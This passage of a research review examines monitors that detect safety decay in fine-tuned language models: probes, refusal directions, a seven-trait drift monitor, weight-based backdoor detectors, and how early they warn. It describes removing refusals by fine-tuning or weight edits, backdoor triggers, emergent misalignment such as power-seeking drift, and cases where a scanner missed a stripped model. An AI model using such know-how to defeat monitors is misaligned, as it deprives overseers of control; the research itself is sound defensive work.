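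When a jailbreak had worked, the harm signal in the activations was usually strong over the first 32 tokens of the answer, even if it had been weak on the prompt. These attacks were on unmodified models, not fine-tuned ones, but they show the same gap between detecting harm and acting on it.

*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) traces this gap to different components. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. The paper measures recognition with a probe and uses a second score to measure how far each block pushes the activation towards refusal on harmful prompts. After safety training, the MLPs' push towards refusal is more concentrated in the late layers.

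*DataShield* found that after harmless fine-tuning, the models' scores for both perceived harmfulness and compliance increased from the middle layers onward. A monitor looking only for a drop in perceived harmfulness would have registered this as an improvement.

Some ways of removing a model's refusals also damage its ability to recognise harmful requests more than others. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) made Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B comply with harmful requests in three ways: supervised fine-tuning on harmful answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance, and a weight edit that removed the refusal direction. All the altered models scored close to the maximum for harmfulness. They were then asked whether harmful requests broke safety policy and whether an assistant should refuse them. The models trained by reinforcement learning answered about as well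 as the originals, while the supervised models did far worse. The edited Llama stayed near the original, and the edited Qwen fell in between.

Kabir and Tiganj conclude that supervised fine-tuning destroyed the internal representation of harm. The probe results above make this doubtful, because the same kind of training left harmful and harmless prompts separable. The models may have become worse at answering questions of any kind. The supervised Llama's score on a school mathematics test fell from 77% to 2%. Kabir and Tiganj acknowledge that they did not match the training settings of the two methods or repeat the runs with other random seeds.

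A second reported difference between the reward-trained and supervised models appears only in Qwen. When a prompt told the models to reflect on safety before answering, harmfulness on a five-point scale fell from 5.0 to 1.0 in the reward-trained Qwen but only from 4.8 to 4.1 in the supervised one. In Llama, reflection helped both models about as much, with harmfulness falling from 5.0 to 2.7 in the reward-trained model and from 4.9 to 2.5 in the supervised one.

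### Probes carried to other models

If pretraining creates the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts, a probe fitted on a base model should also work on models derived from it. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested this on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each had an instruction-tuned chat version and a reasoning version trained on text generated by a stronger model, a method called distillation.

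The training prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. Both kinds were designed to contain alarming words, which makes it hard for a probe to succeed by detecting keywords. For instance, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe because it concerns a computer program.

Tsatsos measured how far the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated in each successor. It rotated by 17° to 35°, but the frozen probe's AUROC, which started between 0.878 and 0.931, changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, the change was −0.015 to +0.053.

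Geometry explains part of this. If two groups of scores are equally spread and the direction between them turns by an angle θ, a frozen probe keeps cos θ of the separation. At 35° that is 82%, and the invented table shows how little this lowers AUROC. On the distilled models, the probes kept even more, 88% to 98%. Some of the rotation was probably at right angles to the probe's weights, where it has no effect.

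Tsatsos also built 38 directions from labels unrelated to harm, such as whether a prompt was longer than the median, and distillation rotated them about as much as it rotated the safety direction. So a 30° angle between an old and a new direction is weak evidence that fine-tuning has damaged safety in particular.

The probes were less effective at detecting harmful prompts. They beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC on XSTest, but by 0.03 to 0.20 on OR-Bench. At their default threshold, they flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts that sound harmful. A threshold that caught 90% of unsafe prompts on XSTest caught only 19% to 34% on OR-Bench, so changing the test prompts partway through a training run could by itself cause a false alarm.

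These models also moved in the opposite direction from alignment decay, since the chat models gained safety training. Tsatsos did not measure refusals.

Frozen probes fared much worse in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, by Duan. Duan fitted probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B to detect harmfulness, personal information and high-stakes situations, and to tell unsafe prompts from safe ones that resemble them. Duan then updated the models in 12 ways and tested the frozen probes at six layers, with five versions of each probe, counting a drop of 0.05 or more in AUROC as large.

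Quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory, caused a large drop in frozen AUROC in at most 3% of cases. LoRA fine-tuning caused one in 43%, although the training data covered general instructions, safe behaviour and the removal of personal information. Safety training on a model that Duan had already quantised caused one in 54%. Frozen AUROC can therefore fall even when the training is meant to make a model safer.

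Across all updates, 36% of the harmfulness results showed a large drop. Quantisation produced a third of the results but almost none of the large drops, so fine-tuning must have caused a large drop in at least half of its cases. Personal-information probes were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of all cases, and probes that compared unsafe prompts with similar safe ones were the most stable, at 8%.

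Retraining the probes on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance. Realigning the new activations with the old ones, which takes less work and needs no labelled prompts, also recovered most of it, and repaired all 111 failures on which Duan tried it. The updated models still contained the information that separates harmful from harmless prompts, but represented it differently.

Duan and Tsatsos may have got different results because they read the activations differently. Tsatsos chose the best layer and averaged over the last eight tokens of the plain prompt. Duan included weaker layers and used only the last token of the chat-formatted prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations reflect the model's upcoming behaviour. Neither Duan nor Tsatsos tested this explanation.

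Duan's results conflict less with those of *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* than the papers' titles suggest. A probe whose score falls from 0.95 to 0.85 still ranks most prompts correctly, even though Duan's definition counts that as a large drop.

### A scanner tested on 14 models

Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, tried to use separation to find models that have lost their safety training. The scanner runs 16 pairs of similar prompts, such as a question about building an explosive and one about building a birdhouse. For each layer between 40% and 80% of the way through the model, it extracts a direction by the same subtraction of averages and projects every prompt on it. The separation score is:

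separation = (mean harmful projection − mean harmless projection) / pooled standard deviation

The scanner keeps the layer with the highest score. Since it computes a new direction for each model, it works like a refitted probe. A score above 3.5 passes, and one below 2 is critical.

Messenger scanned 14 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and measured how often each complied with 20 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. Models that separated harmful from harmless prompts more clearly tended to comply less often (Pearson correlation −0.546, p = 0.043), but the rank correlation was weaker and could be due to chance (−0.423, p = 0.13).

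The score mostly separates models into two broad groups. All six models below 3.5 complied with at least 75% of the requests, but compliance among the eight above 3.5 ranged from 5% to 100%. Recalculating the rank correlation for those eight from Messenger's published scores gives only about −0.2. Early checkpoints in a monitored fine-tuning run would usually belong to the upper group, where the score predicts behaviour least well.

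Messenger tested the thresholds by recalculating them 14 times, leaving out one model each time and then classifying it. This classified 10 of the 14 models (71%) correctly. Two of the four errors may have come from wrong labels, since the scanner gave low ratings to models that did comply with nearly every request. One of these was Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, which was labeled as an ordinary instruction-tuned model but complied with 95% of the requests. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* excluded the same model because it refused so little to begin with.

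The scores are also imprecise. Messenger recomputed them on random resamples of the 16 pairs, and in 26 of 42 cases the 95% interval included the pass threshold. The method overestimates separation because it uses the same prompts to choose the direction and to measure separation along it. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 8.37, above its interval of 3.64 to 7.95.

Messenger sorts the modified models into four kinds.

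| Kind of modification | Example | Separation | Direction compared with original | Compliance | Signal that detects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training absent or removed | Two Llama base models, two Dolphin fine-tunes | 0.5–1.4 | Varies | 75–95% | Low separation |
| Weight edit that weakens and rotates the direction | An edited Llama-3.1-8B | 3.3 (original 5.7) | Cosine as low as 0.30 | 93% | Low separation or rotation |
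| Weight edit that only rotates the direction | An edited Gemma-2-9B | 4.5 (original 4.7) | Average cosine 0.84 | 100% | Rotation |
| Fine-tuning that leaves the geometry intact | DarkIdol, from Llama-3.1-8B | 5.5 (original 5.7) | Preserved | 97% | Neither |

The first kind conflicts with the base-model results above. Messenger argues that a model without safety training never learns to separate harmful from harmless content. By the formula in the invented example, the separations of 0.48 and 0.69 for the two base models correspond to AUROCs of 0.63 and 0.69. But refitted probes reached at least 0.907 on one of those two models, Llama-3.1-8B, and on other base models.

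The difference may come from the method, since a direction from 16 pairs is a much rougher estimate than a probe fitted on 400 prompts. The formatting may matter too, since *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* gave the base models the chat format of their aligned versions. Low separation in Messenger's scan may therefore reflect a lack of instruction tuning rather than a lack of safety.

The evidence that the third kind can be detected is also weak. To pass the comparison with the original, a model needs a cosine above 0.8 and a change in separation below 20%. At the layer where the original Gemma separates the prompts best, the edited model had a cosine of 0.83 and a separation 15% lower, so it would pass. Messenger reports that the edited model failed at most layers, which is hard to reconcile with an average cosine of 0.84.

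The scanner failed most clearly on DarkIdol, a public fine-tune whose maker set out to remove its restrictions. Its separation stayed between 4.0 and 5.5 at every layer from 20% to 90% of the model's depth, so choosing another layer in that range would not have helped. Messenger suggests that the fine-tuning may have changed only the last layers or the output, but did not verify this.

Messenger presents DarkIdol as one of four kinds of modification, but it may be the usual outcome of harmful fine-tuning. The six models in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* and the three in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* also stopped refusing while harmful and harmless prompts stayed separable. A high score would therefore be weak evidence of safety in the cases a fine-tuning monitor has to catch ("From a signal to a decision" covers what a clean reading can establish). The scan that missed DarkIdol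 took 10 to 40 seconds, while behavioural testing caught it with 20 prompts in two to three minutes.

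## Monitors that combine several directions

A probe or a refusal direction tracks one property of a model, while fine-tuning can change many. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) measured the effect of fine-tuning on 15 aspects of alignment and found it uneven, with safety, factual accuracy and controllability often among the worst affected. The models' internal directions for related concepts shifted along with their behaviour, which is a reason to track several directions at once. Nghiem and colleagues have tested this idea most fully, with a monitor designed to detect emergent misalignment rather than lost refusals.

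### Seven directions from the untuned model

Nghiem and colleagues chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting human correction), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts to encourage it and five to encourage the opposite. One harmlessness prompt tells the model to refuse requests that could cause harm, and one opposing prompt tells it to ignore safety and ethics.

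They combined every system prompt with the same 30 questions, such as "Is it ever okay to lie?", and recorded activations at the last token of the input, which gave 150 activations for the trait and 150 against it. As with the refusal direction, they subtracted one group's average activation from the other's to get a direction d for each trait, then scaled d to a length of 1.

Both groups contain the same questions, so the subtraction cancels their subject matter and leaves the effect of the instructions. The harmlessness direction therefore captures how the model's activations change when someone tells it to be harmless. Tests are needed to show whether it also tracks how harmless the model is.

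The researchers added the directions to the activations at several layers and chose the layer where this changed the answers most while leaving them coherent. This was layer 14 in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, 16 in Qwen 2.5 7B and 21 in Gemma 2 9B.

They extract the directions once, from the aligned reference, and use them unchanged at every checkpoint. This is risky because frozen probes can fail when fine-tuning rearranges the activations. Aneja, Mittal and colleagues offer some reassurance in *Intrinsic Guardrails*, where they found that the geometry of personality traits such as "evil" and sycophancy stayed highly stable between aligned models and their corrupted fine-tunes.

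At each checkpoint the model reads 115 neutral prompts. There are 25 each on technical, ethical, emotional and casual subjects, and 15 that press the model to agree with the user. None of them mentions the traits. The monitor averages the activations at the last input token into a single vector, h̄ₖ, and compares it with the reference's average, h̄₀:

drift along trait t = (h̄ₖ − h̄₀) · dₜ / ‖h̄₀‖

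The seven results form the drift vector. Dividing by ‖h̄₀‖ makes models comparable, because the length of their average activation varies by a factor of about 80.

The seven directions overlap, with cosines between pairs of traits as large as ±0.66, so a model that moves along one trait usually moves along others too. Across 48 fine-tuning runs, the single axis that best summarised the final drift explained 78.6% of the variation. Movement along this axis is mostly a loss of harmlessness and helpfulness and a gain in power-seeking. The overlap alone accounts for some of the axis's dominance. Random drifts of the same size, measured on the same seven directions, usually gave a main axis that explained at most 54.5% of the variation.

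### From a drift vector to an alarm

Each fine-tuning run used LoRA on 1,000 examples for two epochs, with 13 checkpoints. The researchers used four datasets for calibration: code with deliberate security holes, a mostly harmless mixture with some harmful requests and compliant answers, bad medical advice, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems meant as a harmless control. Running every combination of model and dataset with three random seeds gave 48 runs and 624 checkpoints.

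They then measured each checkpoint's misalignment rate with 72 open-ended questions from Betley and colleagues' work, such as "I feel bored". Each checkpoint answered every question once, and GPT-4o scored the answers for alignment from 0 to 100. The misalignment rate is the share of answers that scored below 30, after excluding code, refusals and incoherent text.

A random forest, fitted separately for each model, predicts a checkpoint's misalignment rate from the seven drift numbers. Each of its many decision trees sorts the calibration checkpoints into groups by a series of cut-offs on the drift numbers, then predicts that a new checkpoint will have the average misalignment rate of the group it falls into. The forest averages the trees' predictions and raises an alarm if the result is above 6%. A checkpoint counts as dangerous if its measured rate is above 6%.

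The researchers chose the 6% threshold by fitting the forest on two seeds and testing it on the third. A 5% threshold scored slightly better overall but missed 16.0% of dangerous checkpoints, compared with 8.4% at the 6% threshold.

A single answer can change a run's label, because four misaligned answers out of 72 give 5.6% and five give 6.9%, on either side of the 6% threshold. Five out of 72 is compatible with a true rate between about 3% and 15%. The labels are more reliable than this suggests, probably because most runs ended well away from the threshold. Gemini 2.5 Flash regraded the same stored answers from the final checkpoints of the 36 test runs and put every run on the same side of the threshold as GPT-4o had.

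For the test, Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned the four models on three further datasets: number sequences with sinister associations, risky financial advice, and subtle misinformation on medical, legal and security questions. These 36 runs produced 468 checkpoints, of which 217 were dangerous.

The scoring discards refusals, so it can't detect a change in how often a model refuses. A second test, with 140 prompts (20 for each trait) and a different judge, partly fills this gap. The monitor's alarms agreed with a drop on this test at 96.4% of checkpoints, although for Qwen the monitor missed 21% of the checkpoints rated dangerous on this test. However, only 20 of the prompts concern harmlessness, and the study reports no attack success rates.

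### The monitor against simpler signals

The researchers compared the seven traits with other signals on the same 468 checkpoints. For each signal, they fitted regressors to the same calibration runs. The table shows the version that missed the fewest dangerous checkpoints, except for the persona direction, whose version they chose using calibration data. "Linear" means a weighted sum of the inputs.

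| Signal | Regressor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Seven traits | linear | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
| Main axis of the seven traits | random forest | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
| "Evil" persona direction | linear | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Activation distance | random forest | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
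| Seven main axes of activation drift (PCA) | linear | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
| Seven axes fitted to misalignment rates | linear | 19.8% | 2.0% | 0.960 |
| Sparse autoencoder, 256 features | linear | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |
| Size of LoRA weight change, by layer | linear | 17.1% | 10.8% | 0.937 |
| Size of LoRA weight change, total | random forest | 50.2% | 16.7% | 0.760 |
| Training loss | random forest | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

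The seven traits missed four dangerous checkpoints out of 217 and raised five false alarms. Resampling whole runs gives a 95% interval of 0.4% to 3.6% for the miss rate, compared with 7.8% to 32.1% for the main axis, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Training loss is a poor warning sign of misalignment, though the two are related. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned several models on narrow harmful datasets and found that, within one dataset, misalignment mostly rose as the loss fell. But the loss also falls in harmless runs, and its usual level differs between datasets, so a loss that indicates misalignment when training on medical advice may not indicate it when training on number sequences.

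The persona direction is the difference between a model's activations when it gives evil answers and when it gives helpful ones. Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed computing it this way in 2025. The monitor using this direction missed few dangerous checkpoints but also flagged a quarter of the safe ones.

The PCA baseline uses principal component analysis to find the seven directions along which the activations moved most in the calibration runs. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a fixed list.

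The table understates how well the sparse autoencoder can perform. With another regressor, its AUROC was 0.975, close to that of the seven traits, although it still missed 42% of dangerous checkpoints at the 6% cut-off. It ranked the checkpoints well but predicted rates that were too low. Activation distance shows the same pattern to a lesser degree, so giving each signal its own threshold might narrow the gap.

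This sparse autoencoder was also tiny. It had 256 features and trained in a few seconds, while the one Wang and colleagues trained on GPT-4o had 2.1 million features. A single feature from the larger autoencoder, most active on speech by morally questionable characters, perfectly separated their aligned fine-tunes from the misaligned ones. The test was not blind, because they had found that feature by examining misaligned fine-tunes. Still, it suggests that the weak result for the 256-feature autoencoder was due more to its size than to the method.

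Much of the seven traits' success depends on the choice of regressor. With a linear regressor, they did worse than the seven PCA axes. With boosted trees, which are built one after another to correct earlier errors, they missed only 2.3% of dangerous checkpoints but raised false alarms at 11.6% of safe ones. The random forest had a false-alarm rate of 2.0%, but the calibration data did not clearly favour it. It led by about a percentage point on one measure, while boosted trees led on AUROC. A team choosing by AUROC would have had nearly six times as many false alarms, so 2.0% is best read as the favourable end of a range.

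The test set also makes false alarms easy to avoid. Of its 251 safe checkpoints, 156 come from the number-sequence runs, which changed the models little and made none of them misaligned. The other 95 come from the early part of runs in which the model later became misaligned.

### Two Llama runs with the same drift

The main axis explains most of the variation in drift, but monitoring it alone missed ten times as many dangerous checkpoints as monitoring all seven traits. Nghiem and colleagues give the example of two Llama runs that ended about equally far along the axis, at 0.49. The misalignment rate was 4.0% after training on insecure code and 29.2% after training on subtle misinformation.

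Projecting seven numbers onto one axis gives a weighted sum, so very different profiles can have the same total. On this axis harmlessness has a weight of 0.60 and helpfulness 0.52. A model whose helpfulness alone drops by 0.58 and a model whose harmlessness alone drops by 0.50 would both move by about −0.30, though the first may only have become terse while the second may have become dangerous. The two real runs also had the same total but different profiles, and the random forest uses that difference.

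The insecure-code run was part of the calibration data, so a monitor using only the main axis would have treated 0.49 as safe for Llama. That would explain why Llama accounts for 35 of the axis's 41 misses. The main axis alone worked much better for the other three models.

Direction did not always help to distinguish harmful data from harmless data, though. In Llama and Gemma, nearly every dataset pushed the model the same way along the main axis. Along that axis, school mathematics and bad medical advice differed only in how far they pushed it. In Mistral and Qwen, harmless data also moved the model in a somewhat different direction.

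### Safe and reckless sports stories

The harmless runs in the main test barely drifted, so that test can't show whether the monitor reacts to danger or to drift in general. To test this, Nghiem and colleagues ran a matched control. They took a dataset of first-person stories that encourage reckless behaviour in extreme sports and had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious story for each prompt. They then fine-tuned each of the four models on 1,000 stories of one kind or the other, with three seeds. The two kinds of run had the same prompts and length, so the step number can't distinguish them.

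| Final checkpoint | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift, reckless stories | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Drift, safe stories | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Measured misalignment, reckless | 22.2% | 26.4% | 7.4% | 21.7% |
| Measured misalignment, safe | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Predicted misalignment, reckless | 16.3% | 14.7% | 6.4% | 16.3% |
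| Predicted misalignment, safe | 3.4% | 4.3% | 2.5% | 0.6% |

Harmless fine-tuning also caused a lot of drift. Safe stories produced 72% as much drift as reckless ones in Llama, and 65% as much in Qwen. Llama drifted further on safe stories than any of the other three models did on reckless ones, so no single limit on drift could separate safe from reckless fine-tuning in all four models.

The monitor had seen neither kind of story, yet its predictions for the safe runs stayed below 6%. Over all 312 checkpoints, it missed 6.2% of the dangerous ones and raised false alarms on 0.9% of the safe ones. This test gives stronger evidence than the main one that the monitor responds to what the training data teaches.

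The monitor was weakest on Qwen, where misalignment only just crossed the threshold. It missed four of Qwen's eight dangerous checkpoints, and at the end of training it flagged one of the three reckless runs. All six misses across the four models had measured misalignment rates between 6.1% and 8.3%, which is one or two answers out of 72 above the threshold. Some of these checkpoints may be mislabeled, but mild misalignment is also the first kind a monitor would have to detect in a real run.

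### What the calibration data must contain

The three test datasets were new to the monitor, but two of them consist of harmful advice, like the bad medical advice in the calibration set. When Nghiem and colleagues left out one calibration dataset at a time and tested on it, the results were much worse. Balanced accuracy (the average of the share of dangerous checkpoints flagged and the share of safe ones left alone) was 71.7%. Calibrated without the bad medical advice, the monitor missed 85% of the dangerous checkpoints in that dataset for Llama and all of them for Qwen and Gemma.

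In a larger test, the researchers regrouped eight datasets by kind. They left all three harmful-advice datasets out of calibration and tested on them, which gave 468 checkpoints, 316 of them dangerous.

| Calibration data | Dangerous checkpoints available for calibration (Llama / Mistral / Qwen / Gemma) | Missed | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything except harmful advice | 29 / 98 / 8 / 29 | 7.6% | 5.3% | 0.978 |
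| The same, without the reckless sports stories | 3 / 65 / 0 / 0 | 68.0% | 0.0% | 0.674 |

With the sports stories in the calibration set, the monitor caught most harmful advice without having seen any, so it did transfer between subjects. Without the sports stories, it missed every dangerous checkpoint in Llama, Qwen and Gemma. It missed only 1.9% in Mistral, which still had 65 dangerous examples because it had become misaligned on the code and mixed data.

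For Qwen and Gemma, the failure follows from how a random forest works. It averages misalignment rates from the calibration checkpoints, so its prediction can never exceed the highest of them. If no calibration checkpoint was above 6%, the alarm can't go off, whatever the drift vector looks like. The 68% figure is therefore weak evidence about whether the seven traits carry information on harmful advice, but it does show that a team has to produce badly misaligned versions of its own model before it can use the monitor. Nghiem and colleagues also consider the shortage of dangerous examples an important explanation, though they note that removing a dataset changes the calibration data in other ways too.

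On Mistral, the monitor failed in a different place. Fine-tuning on GSM8K, the harmless control, pushed the model's misalignment over 6% at nine checkpoints, and the monitor missed all nine when it was calibrated only on the other three datasets, two of them plainly harmful. This is the clearest case in the calibration data of harmless training causing measurable misalignment. Nine checkpoints from one model are too few for a firm conclusion, but a developer fine-tuning on ordinary data is in the same position.

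The section "From a signal to a decision" covers the limits of a calibrated monitor on other models and training methods. Even within one model, the monitor's alarm usually came at the same checkpoint as the misbehaviour ("Whether the signals move before behaviour does").

### Which traits the monitor needs

Any seven directions capture more than one does, so Nghiem and colleagues tested whether the choice of traits matters. They extracted seven directions for concepts unrelated to alignment, such as verbosity, humour and formality, and drew another seven at random. A random forest missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints using the unrelated concepts and 43.9% using the random directions, compared with 1.8% using the alignment traits.

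Fewer than seven traits are enough, however. The researchers removed traits one at a time, using only calibration data to decide which to drop. Honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility together missed four dangerous checkpoints and raised five false alarms, the same as all seven. Honesty alone missed just 2.8%, nearly as few as all seven and far fewer than the main axis, which complicates the idea that one number can't work. The list of results for these shrinking sets omits false alarms, though, and a signal can miss little by going off too often, as the persona direction did.

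Choosing a small set of directions is risky. Another calibration test scored each set by its performance on the model where it did worst, and by that test harmlessness, power-seeking and helpfulness looked like the safest three. In the held-out runs, these three directions missed 63 dangerous checkpoints, including every one in Llama.

The most informative traits also differ between models. Harmlessness contributed most in Llama, honesty in Mistral and helpfulness in Qwen, and the typical rank correlation between two models' trait orderings was 0.04. (Gemma's calibration scores were too close to perfect to rank its traits.) Keeping all seven traits therefore guards against picking the wrong ones. A fall in the corrigibility number alone, for example, is not good evidence that the model has become less corrigible.

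The wording of the extraction prompts also matters. When GPT-4.1 paraphrased all 70 of them, the monitor's ranking again hardly changed (AUROC 0.984), but its miss rate at the 6% threshold rose from 1.8% to 8.8%.

### Signals from the weights alone

All of these signals except training loss and LoRA weight size require running the model. A team could instead inspect the weight change without processing any prompts, which would suit a repository that hosts thousands of adapters (files of LoRA weights). In the comparison above, the total size of the change was close to useless, but its size in each layer did about as well as the main axis of the seven traits.

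Monitors can use the directions of a weight change as well as its size. A weight change is a matrix, and any matrix is a sum of simple pieces. Each piece responds to one input direction and writes to one output direction, and its size is called its singular value. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) found that the largest pieces of a weight change correspond to newly learned behaviour. They used these pieces to detect backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model drop its safety rules. Across nine set-ups, flagging activations that stood out along these directions caught 93% to 100% of the answers in which a trigger was present, with false alarms below 1%.

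That method finds the directions in the weights but still needs activations to raise an alarm. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) use only the weights. They summarise each adapter in 20 statistics on its singular values, and a linear classifier separated backdoored adapters from clean ones without error in three model families. This shows that weights can reveal whether an adapter was deliberately tampered with, but not that they reveal how far a model's behaviour has decayed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions work by Fierro and Roger that bears more directly on misalignment, and calls their evidence preliminary.

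*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) is the study that most directly links weights to harmful behaviour. Paul fixed the hypotheses in advance and made 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Ten were healthy, fine-tuned on answers that people preferred. Another 14 were trained on reversed preferences with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one of two answers. Eight of these learned to prefer the more harmful answer and six the less helpful one. Most of the rest were made without training, by writing activation directions straight into the weights.

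Paul computed three kinds of statistic for every layer. The first kind measures the size of the change. The second measures its shape, and includes the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. The stable rank is 1 if the change consists of a single piece and 8 if it consists of eight equal pieces. The third kind compares the directions of the largest pieces with those of an average healthy adapter, and contributed most to the classifier.

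The classifier separated healthy adapters from altered ones perfectly (AUROC 1.00), but the test set had only 11 adapters. Paul then gave each model the harmful requests in HEx-PHI. The healthy models complied with 11.2% on average, those trained towards harm with 26.6%, and those trained towards unhelpfulness with 15.3%. Across the 24 healthy and DPO adapters, the classifier's estimated probability of drift had a rank correlation of 0.72 with compliance.

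The correlation of 0.72 mostly reflects the gap between two groups, as Paul acknowledges. The healthy adapters had drift probabilities near 0.001 and the DPO ones near 0.999, with almost nothing in between. With ten adapters of one kind and 14 of the other, a label of "healthy" or "altered" could reach a correlation of 0.85 if every altered adapter complied more than every healthy one. So the result gives no reason to think the score measures how harmful an adapter is.

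Within the harm-trained group, the size of the weight change had a rank correlation of about 0.99 with compliance. But both grew with the number of training steps, and the step count had a correlation of 0.986 with compliance, so it would have predicted compliance about as well.

A more serious problem is that the healthy adapters came from ordinary supervised fine-tuning and the altered ones from DPO, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the training method instead of drift. Its failure on the third group suggests the same. It gave every adapter made without training a lower drift score than every DPO adapter, an AUROC of 0.00. But those adapters had broken the model, which produced only repetitive nonsense, so the result is weak evidence of how the classifier would treat a working adapter from another method. Testing it on DPO adapters trained on the original, unreversed preferences,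 the counterpart of the safe sports stories, would settle the matter, but Paul's study has none.

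## Whether the signals move before behaviour does

There is little evidence that any internal signal moves before behaviour does. Some results that researchers describe as early warnings show how little bad training data it takes to move a signal, not when the signal moves.

### Steps and dose

Lead time is the number of training steps by which the signal precedes the misbehaviour in a single run. Researchers can also measure a lead in dose by training several models on data with different shares of bad examples and comparing the finished models. If the signal appears at 5% bad data and the misbehaviour only at 25%, the signal leads by 20 percentage points.

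If only the number of bad examples mattered, a signal that moves at a lower percentage of bad data than behaviour does would also move earlier in a training run. In a dataset of 6,000 examples, 5% is 300, and a run on purely bad data passes that number early. But harmless examples can cancel the effect of bad ones. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that training on 200 harmless examples completely removed the misalignment from a model that had become misaligned by training on insecure code. A model trained on 5% bad data gets 19 harmless examples for every bad one, so it might never become misaligned, however long the run lasted.

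### Timing the trait-space alarm

Nghiem and colleagues provide the best measurement of how many steps a signal moves before behaviour does. Their monitor predicts a checkpoint's misalignment rate from its drift along seven trait directions. Of their 36 test runs, 24 became dangerous, meaning that the measured misalignment rate rose above 6%. For each of these, they counted the steps from when the predicted rate first exceeded 6% to when the measured rate did. The average lead was 0.4 steps and the median was 0.

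| Alarm compared with measured misbehaviour | Runs | Model and training data |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps earlier | 1 | Qwen, risky financial advice |
| 10 steps earlier | 3 | Llama, risky financial advice |
| Same checkpoint | 16 | All others |
| 10 steps later | 4 | Gemma, subtle misinformation (3); Qwen, risky financial advice (1) |

The paper gives the number of early, simultaneous and late alarms. The last column follows from the paper's error counts for each model and dataset, and these assignments reproduce the average, (20 + 30 − 40)/24 = 0.4. All the early alarms came from one dataset. Llama's 10-step lead appeared with all three random seeds, so it was probably not luck, but Llama showed no lead on subtle misinformation.

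The experiment could not resolve short leads because the researchers saved a checkpoint only every 10 steps, in runs of roughly 125 steps. If the alarm and the misbehaviour both appear at step 50, each could have begun anywhere from step 41 to step 50, so the true lead could be anything from −9 to 9 steps. A recorded lead of 10 steps could be a true lead of 1 to 19. The 16 simultaneous alarms are therefore compatible with either a consistent lead or a consistent lag of a few steps. Resolving a five-step lead would take checkpoints every step or two around the crossing, each with its own behavioural test.

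The problem is worse when the model changes faster. When Nghiem and colleagues trained all the weights, the drift reached its full size within the first 10 steps, rather than about 60 with LoRA. Qi and colleagues' fine-tuning on explicitly harmful data did most of its damage in six steps, which would fit between two of these checkpoints.

Noise in the behavioural test can also create or hide a lead. If all 72 answers can be scored, a checkpoint with a true misalignment rate of 8% has a 31% chance of producing fewer than the five misaligned answers needed to cross the threshold. The test would then record the crossing at least one checkpoint late, and an alarm that went off on time would appear to lead by at least 10 steps. A checkpoint with a true rate of 4% has a 16% chance of producing five or more misaligned answers, which would make an alarm that went off on time look late.

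The average lead is near zero partly because the researchers trained the monitor to predict the misalignment rate at the same checkpoint, so even a perfect monitor would always have a lead of zero. Its early alarms are the five false positives, three in the Llama runs and two in the one Qwen run. To give early warning, a monitor would have to be trained to predict the rate at a later checkpoint, such as one 20 steps ahead. That would directly test whether activations contain information about changes in behaviour that have not yet happened.

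### A feature that responds to 5% bad data

OpenAI's evidence for early warning is that an internal signal appears with a smaller share of bad training data than misaligned behaviour does. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for internal features that become more active when GPT-4o becomes misaligned. They trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the model's middle layer, using text from its pretraining data because they expected the representations behind broad misbehaviour to form during pretraining. They then ran the model on 44 prompts that tend to elicit misaligned answers, before and after fine-tuning it on incorrect advice, and ranked the features by how much their average activation had increased.

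A feature's activation can rise without causing misalignment, so the researchers tested the 1,000 features whose activation rose most. They added each feature's direction to the original model's activations and checked whether the answers became misaligned, limiting the strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent. Ten features had strong effects. Adding any one of them made the original model misbehave, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed the misbehaviour. The "toxic persona" feature controlled misalignment most strongly, although it ranked only tenth by increase in activation.

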